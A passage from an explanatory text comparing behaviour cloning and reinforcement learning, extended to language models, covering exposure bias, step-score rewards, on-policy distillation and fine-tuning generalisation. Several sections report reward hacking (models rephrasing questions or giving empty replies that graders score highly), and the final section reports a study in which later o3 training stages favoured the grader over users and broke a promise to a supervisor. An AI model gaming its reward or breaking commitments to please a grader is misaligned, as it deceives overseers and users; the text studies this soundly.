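A likely reason is that the reward had been trained to separate the expert from the latest version of the original agent. A new agent starts out clumsy and visits states that neither of them visited, where the reward may be arbitrary. Inferring a reward can therefore move the problem of unseen states from the policy to the reward.

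Sapora and colleagues reduced this problem by training several reward models on data from several agents, keeping the data from all earlier versions, and occasionally restarting the agents at random. The rewards then covered more of the states a new agent would visit, and retraining worked much better. They added a potential-based shaping term to speed up retraining.

With these changes, the inferred rewards transferred better than the clones. In one test, the environment replaced 5% of the agent's actions with random ones. In another, it changed the lengths of the robot's limbs, and the clones' performance dropped markedly. The comparison gives the rewards an advantage, because agents trained on them could practise under the new conditions and the clones could not. But it shows what that practice can add when the only reward comes from demonstrations.

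The planning horizon also affects how well an inferred reward generalises. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) proves that a lower discount can give a better policy when expert data are scarce, for much the same reason that Jiang and colleagues found for learned models. Its bound has one term for error in the inferred reward, with a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, and another for planning with the wrong discount. If the true discount is 0.99, using 0.95 makes that factor 25 times smaller, but the second term can be as large as 80 points out of a possible 100. The bound is loose, but it suggests that an intermediate discount is best, and the paper's experiments on four tasks support this.

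## Does the comparison hold for language models?

Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to train a language model on example answers, is behaviour cloning over tokens, the word fragments that the model writes one at a time. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, write this out for agents that work on a computer by typing commands. An action $a$ is then a whole command with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_\ell$, and

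$$\ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \ln \pi_\theta(y_j \mid s, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

so the ordinary next-token loss is also the cloning loss for commands.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. For a maths problem, the score may be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Some systems add a process reward model, a second network that grades each step of the reasoning. Its grades act as a shaped reward, and some will be wrong because the network learned to grade from examples.

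The comparison with robots is weaker in some respects. The next state of a text is the old text plus one token, so a program can return to any point in an answer and try another continuation, whereas a robot has to discover where its actions lead. An agent that types commands still has to wait for the computer's reply. Tokens also come from a finite list, so the exponential growth in error that Simchowitz and colleagues proved for continuous actions doesn't carry over directly. The linear bound of Foster and colleagues applies if its conditions hold, but in their text-generation experiment longer texts needed a more complicated policy and the loss rose.

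Language models also recover from mistakes differently. The agent in the corridor could step back from a side room into a familiar square, but a wrong token stays in the text, so the model never gets back to a state from the recorded answer. It can still write that the last line was wrong and correct it. If only the final answer counts, the correction adds a few tokens but doesn't lower the reward. How recoverable a mistake is therefore depends on what the reward measures and on whether the model detects the mistake.

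### Do small errors doom long outputs?

If a model makes a mistake on each token with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance that $H$ tokens contain no mistake is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^H$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000. The computer scientist Yann LeCun used this kind of argument in a 2023 talk, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The argument applies the locking corridor calculation to text.

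According to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), the comparison assumes that errors occur independently at a constant rate per step, and that a single error ruins the whole task. A model can also depart from the expert without making a mistake. For example, writing "large" where the recorded answer has "big" adds to the imitation error.

The share of flawless answers depends heavily on whether token errors are independent. Suppose that 95% of answers contain no mistakes and that in the other 5%, which are about an unfamiliar subject, every token has a 2% chance of being wrong. The average error rate is still 0.001 per token, but 95% of 1,000-token answers are flawless, compared with 37% if errors were independent.

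The possibility of recovery changes the result even more. Let $q_t$ be the chance that the answer is on the right track after $t$ steps, and suppose that a model that has gone wrong puts the mistake right with probability $c$ at each step. Then

$$q_{t+1} = (1-\varepsilon)\,q_t + c\,(1-q_t)$$

which settles at $c/(c+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $c = 0.02$, the chance of being on the right track never falls below 95%, however long the answer gets. Only with $c = 0$ does it go to zero.

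Even if both assumptions hold, the formula gives some reason for optimism. A model succeeds half the time on tasks of $\ln 0.5 / \ln(1-\varepsilon)$ steps, or about $0.69/\varepsilon$. That is 69 steps at an accuracy of 99% per step and 693 at 99.9%. The more accurate model can do tasks ten times as long, though a test of single steps would show an improvement of only 0.9 percentage points.

### Exposure bias

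In language modelling, covariate shift is called exposure bias, because the model trains on recorded text but has to continue its own text, including its mistakes, when it is used.

Sinha and colleagues measured a form of this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns five-letter words whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet when answering without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance of having made no mistakes would not have fallen below half until turn 69.

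To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were right, most of the smaller models still did somewhat worse than on the first turn, probably because the text had become long. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the models did. Models with over 200 billion parameters handled the long text almost perfectly if the history was correct, but errors in the history still affected them. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning.

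Self-conditioning is closer to the self-driving car that kept braking because it had just braked than to a robot that drifts into an unfamiliar state. A language model is trained to continue text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums probably does continue with more wrong sums. Self-conditioning can't explain the first mistake in a run, because the history contains no mistakes until then. But it increases the number of later mistakes and makes recovery less likely, so it is a form of compounding error, which the formula $(1-\varepsilon)^H$ leaves out.

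Versions of Qwen3 that learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may explain this because it trains a model on its own text, which is why Ranzato and colleagues proposed it in 2015 as a remedy for exposure bias. But the models also worked out each new turn without referring to their old answers, and their reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in the prompt. Deleting the history also helped models that don't reason first. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of working out each turn afresh.

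Sinha and colleagues also tested how many additions a model could do in one turn while getting at least 80% of the totals right. Without written reasoning, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. Among the reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If no errors were corrected, GPT-5's result would imply a mistake in about one addition in 10,000. Each addition takes several tokens, so the error rate per token would be even lower.

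### Recovery by a cloned agent

Dang and colleagues provide newer evidence on recovery, from longer and more realistic tasks. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on only the first 4,000 to 16,000 tokens of each recording of a stronger model working in a computer terminal. They gave the resulting agent eight attempts at every task in the Terminal-Bench benchmark.

| Tokens kept per recording | Successful attempts | Of these, with a failure the agent fixed | Tasks solved at least once | Training time (hours) |
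|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 78 | 61 | 24 | 10 |
| 8,000 | 97 | 72 | 25 | 22 |
| 12,000 | 111 | 82 | 29 | 35 |
| 16,000 | 110 | 83 | 26 | 51 |

At every length, about three quarters of the successful attempts contained a failure that the agent diagnosed and fixed. If every failure had been final, the agent trained on 12,000 tokens would have succeeded 29 times instead of 111. These agents were trained only by cloning, so agents can learn to recover without reinforcement learning, but they need demonstrations in which the expert recovers. Those recoveries tend to come later in a recording. Pomerleau's shifted road images likewise gave the network examples of recovery.

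Keeping more than 12,000 tokens didn't help. Dang and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between short recordings, which leave out the later stages of the work, and long ones, which include later stages that vary too much for a model to learn reliably from a limited number of recordings. They got better results by training on the short openings first and then adding only continuations to which the partly trained model already assigned a high probability. With recordings of up to 16,000 tokens, this raised the number of successful attempts from 110 to 126, and using half of the long recordings still gave 122.

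### Adding up step scores

A grader that scores every step gives the model more to learn from, but the reward errors can now add up. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a process reward model on human judgements of whether each step of a maths solution was correct. They then used its scores to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, in two ways. One used the ordinary return, the sum of all later scores. The other replaced the sum with the minimum:

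$$G_t = \min(r_t, r_{t+1}, \dots, r_n)$$

for steps up to and including the worst one, and 0 for steps after it. In practice they used a softened version, which gives low scores much more weight than high ones. The idea is that a solution is only as good as its weakest step.

With summed scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the model's average on five maths benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% at the start. One training example shows how this can happen. A wrong solution began with three steps of general thinking, which the grader scored highly, followed by six steps of actual work, some of which it marked down. The scores from the first step onwards added up to 2.54, so training made the opening more likely and the faulty work less likely, and the model learned to think about problems without solving them. With the minimum score instead of the sum, every step of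 the same solution became less likely, and the first wrong step most of all.

Summing the step scores recreates the loitering problem. If a grader gives 0.9 to any harmless step, 10 such steps total 9 points and 40 total 36, while the minimum is 0.9 in both cases. Using the minimum also limits the effect of inaccurate scores. If each score is off by at most $\delta$, the minimum is too, however many steps there are.

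Taking the minimum is not potential-based shaping, though. It replaces the sum in the objective, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same. One large scoring error can still mislead training if it covers the entire answer. This happened after about 270 updates, when the model trained on the minimum alone began to give irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. The grader scored these highly because it judges each step without information about whether more steps will follow.

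| Reward used to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average on five benchmarks (%) | Average without AMC23 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.5 | 37.5 |
| Final answers only | 48.3 | 45.3 |
| Minimum of step scores | 49.3 | 45.4 |
| Minimum, plus final answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 | 46.0 |

These results come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't show the later breakdown. Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems prevented the breakdown and gave the highest average, but nearly all of the gain in the average came from one benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60% to 82.5%. The combined reward was also best on two other starting models, by 2 to 3 points. Step scores had a clearer benefit for training speed, as training with them took about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy as training on final answers.

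### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, changed what the grader measures instead of how the scores are combined. They take a second language model, the prover, and ask how likely it is to finish the solution correctly from a given point. A step's reward is the change in this probability:

$$F(s, s') = V^{\text{prover}}(s') - V^{\text{prover}}(s)$$

This reward has the potential form, with $\gamma = 1$ and the prover's chance of success as the potential. A step that only restates the question leaves that chance unchanged, so it receives zero reward. When Setlur and colleagues instead used a strong prover's chance of success as the reward, the model learned to rephrase the question repeatedly and never solved it.

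The progress terms telescope over a complete solution. After the last step, the prover's chance of success is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the total is the outcome minus the prover's chance at the start. Adding this total to the ordinary reward counts the outcome twice, so even a poor prover would leave the best policy unchanged.

However, Setlur and colleagues don't add up the progress of later steps. They credit each step with

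$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[V^{\text{prover}}(s') - V^{\text{prover}}(s)\big]$$

where $Q^\pi$ is the model's own chance of reaching the right answer after that step, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the progress term. The first part looks ahead to the end of the solution, but the second looks only one step ahead. The guarantee for potential-based shaping therefore doesn't apply, and a prover that overrates a bad step can make the model favour it. This is the one-step bias that Sun and colleagues found with an imperfect oracle. Setlur and colleagues accept it because they want the prover to influence which steps the model tries. They note the resemblance to AggreVaTe, and keep $Q^\pi$ so that the model can become better than the prover.

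The prover has to differ from the model being trained, but it shouldn't be too strong. Suppose a good step raises the model's chance of success from 10% to 30%. For a prover that gets four attempts and keeps the best one, the chance rises from 34% to 76%, which makes the step stand out more. With 32 attempts, it rises from 97% to almost 100%, so a good step is hard to tell from a useless one. In the experiments on searching for solutions, four attempts worked best for most models.

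In reinforcement learning on maths problems, models with 2 and 9 billion parameters were more than 7% more accurate when trained with the progress reward than with the final-answer reward. They also reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the training samples. The smaller model worked best as the prover for both, even though the models in training soon overtook it. These results are strong evidence that step rewards can help, but they don't show that progress is a better measure than the minimum, because Setlur and colleagues always included the final answer in the reward and used different models from Cheng, Qiao and colleagues.

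### Does fine-tuning only memorise?

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can cope with rules that they haven't trained on. ("SFT" is supervised fine-tuning.) In one task, a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model had to find its way through a city, using compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rules. The table gives the percentages of card problems solved and navigation steps correct under the new rules.

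| Task under the new rules | Starting point | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Fine-tuning made the models worse under the new rules in every case, while reinforcement learning made them better. But reinforcement learning started from a model that had already had some fine-tuning, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to keep the answers in the right format.

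In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to the training data. They argue that if the rules in the prompt never change during training, a clone need not learn to use them. They tested this with Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained models with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then tested them with prompts that specified different commands, such as numbers. In one version of the test, the prompt asked for numbers but the program accepted only the old words. The table gives success rates in per cent for a Qwen model.

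| Training | Original puzzle | Numbers as commands | Larger grid, two boxes | Prompt asks for numbers, program accepts old words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 93 |
| Cloning, answers only, varied commands | 91 | 89 | 9 | 0 |
| Cloning, written reasoning, varied commands | 100 | 98 | 40 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 69 | 10 | 0 |

The first clone could still solve the puzzle but ignored the new instructions. Training with a different set of made-up command names in each example fixed this. Harder puzzles required demonstrations that included the reasoning.

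This is good evidence that Chu and colleagues' result depends on the demonstrations and isn't inherent to cloning. It is weaker as a comparison of the two methods. In Sokoban, the reinforcement learner earned its reward for matching the expert's move, not for solving the puzzle, so its training was a form of one-step imitation. The card game did reward correct solutions, and the best clone solved 89% of problems with face cards worth 11 to 13, compared with 80% for the reinforcement learner. But the demonstrations with reasoning came from another model, which Lin and colleagues had trained on the same task by reinforcement learning.

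Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about the data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the training examples to close the gap for models that handle images. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), finds that fine-tuning before reinforcement learning sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. In one case it describes, more elaborate combinations of the two methods had seemed better only because of bugs in the training software. Once the bugs were fixed, plain fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning performed best.

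### Equal amounts of data

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, noticed that earlier comparisons gave reinforcement learning and cloning very different amounts of data. Their reinforcement learner produced eight solutions per maths problem, while cloning usually used one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning, such as science questions and planning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Cloning one correct solution per problem raised it by less.

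Training the clone on as many correct solutions as the reinforcement learner had found, about 39,000, nearly closed the gap. Adding the roughly 98,000 solutions with wrong answers closed it, perhaps because these still contained many correct steps. The larger sets also contained more examples of rare solution methods, and the models trained on them used these methods more often on the new tasks.

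The source of the solutions also mattered. Those from the model trained with reinforcement learning were more useful than those from a stronger model with twice as many parameters. The best mixture at full size took 90% of its solutions from the reinforcement learner and 10% from the stronger model, and a model cloned from that mixture did better than the reinforcement learner. So cloning can match reinforcement learning here, but mostly by copying solutions that a reinforcement learner produced. This supports the cloning loss as a way of training, but doesn't show that cloning could have found those solutions.

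Some of the original gap may also have had little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, several clones trained on one solution per problem scored about 1%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so these clones probably weren't answering in the expected format.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to language models. The student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model reads it and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position. The student then trains to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. A common loss is

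$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t}\big(\ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) - \ln \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

where the texts $s_t$ come from the student. In ordinary distillation, which is plain cloning, they come from the teacher.

Suppose the student writes that 7 × 8 is 54. The teacher's own solutions never contain this line, so a student trained only to imitate them sees no example of what to do next. In on-policy distillation, the teacher may give a high probability to "Wait" at that point, which teaches the student to go back and check. The teacher's labels are also much easier to collect than a human driver's, because the teacher can label every token of an answer in one pass.

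Minimising this loss over whole answers is reinforcement learning with the difference in log-probabilities as the reward. Treating the text so far as fixed and adjusting only the next token's probabilities is DAgger applied to tokens. The second method does not account for how a token affects the rest of the answer, but it still trains on the student's own texts.

How well on-policy distillation works depends on how well the teacher handles text containing the student's mistakes. The models that Sinha and colleagues tested without reasoning did worse when the text contained errors, and a teacher like that might recommend another error. The method also helps less when the teacher is accurate and the student can copy it exactly, as in Sriraman and colleagues' test with an accurate expert. Hou and colleagues' results fit the idea that training text should be close to what the student would write,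 but their students copied finished solutions, so the results don't test on-policy distillation.

### Learning what the grader wants

A model can learn the wrong goal even from a grader that makes no mistakes. If the grader always rewards what the developers intend, a model that pursues their intentions and a model that pursues the grader's approval earn the same reward. The two models behave differently only when what the grader approves of differs from what the developers intend, and the bound of $2H\delta$ does not cover such cases outside the training task.

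Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell these models apart. They fine-tune two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. For the other copy, the preferences are swapped. If the model's code follows the grader's preference in both cases, the model is putting that preference ahead of the users'. Changing only the grader's preference wouldn't be enough, because a model might reasonably infer that users want the same thing.

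As a check, they applied the method to models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the developer. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

They then tested several stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, the company's leadership and a fictional law. Their preferences changed little in choices that didn't involve the grader.

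In the clearest example, which involved honesty, the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The documents about the company's leadership always described the opposite of the grader's preference. The gap between the two columns grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the grader's apparent preference had far more influence on whether the late version kept its word.

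Both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises, probably because they all discussed honesty. The trend varied between coding tests, and the researchers stress that it may not hold outside the kinds of task they tried. Because the run had no safety training, the results don't describe the o3 that the public used. But they are direct evidence that reinforcement learning can increase a model's tendency to follow the grader, and that this tendency carries over to preferences the model only learned about afterwards.

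The comparison is between stages of one run, so it doesn't show how a model trained only by cloning would respond. Such a model never receives a grade, but it may copy text from a model that did. Lin et al. and Hou et al. both got their best results from demonstrations written by models that had gone through reinforcement learning, and neither tested whether the clones had also acquired a tendency to try to please the grader.
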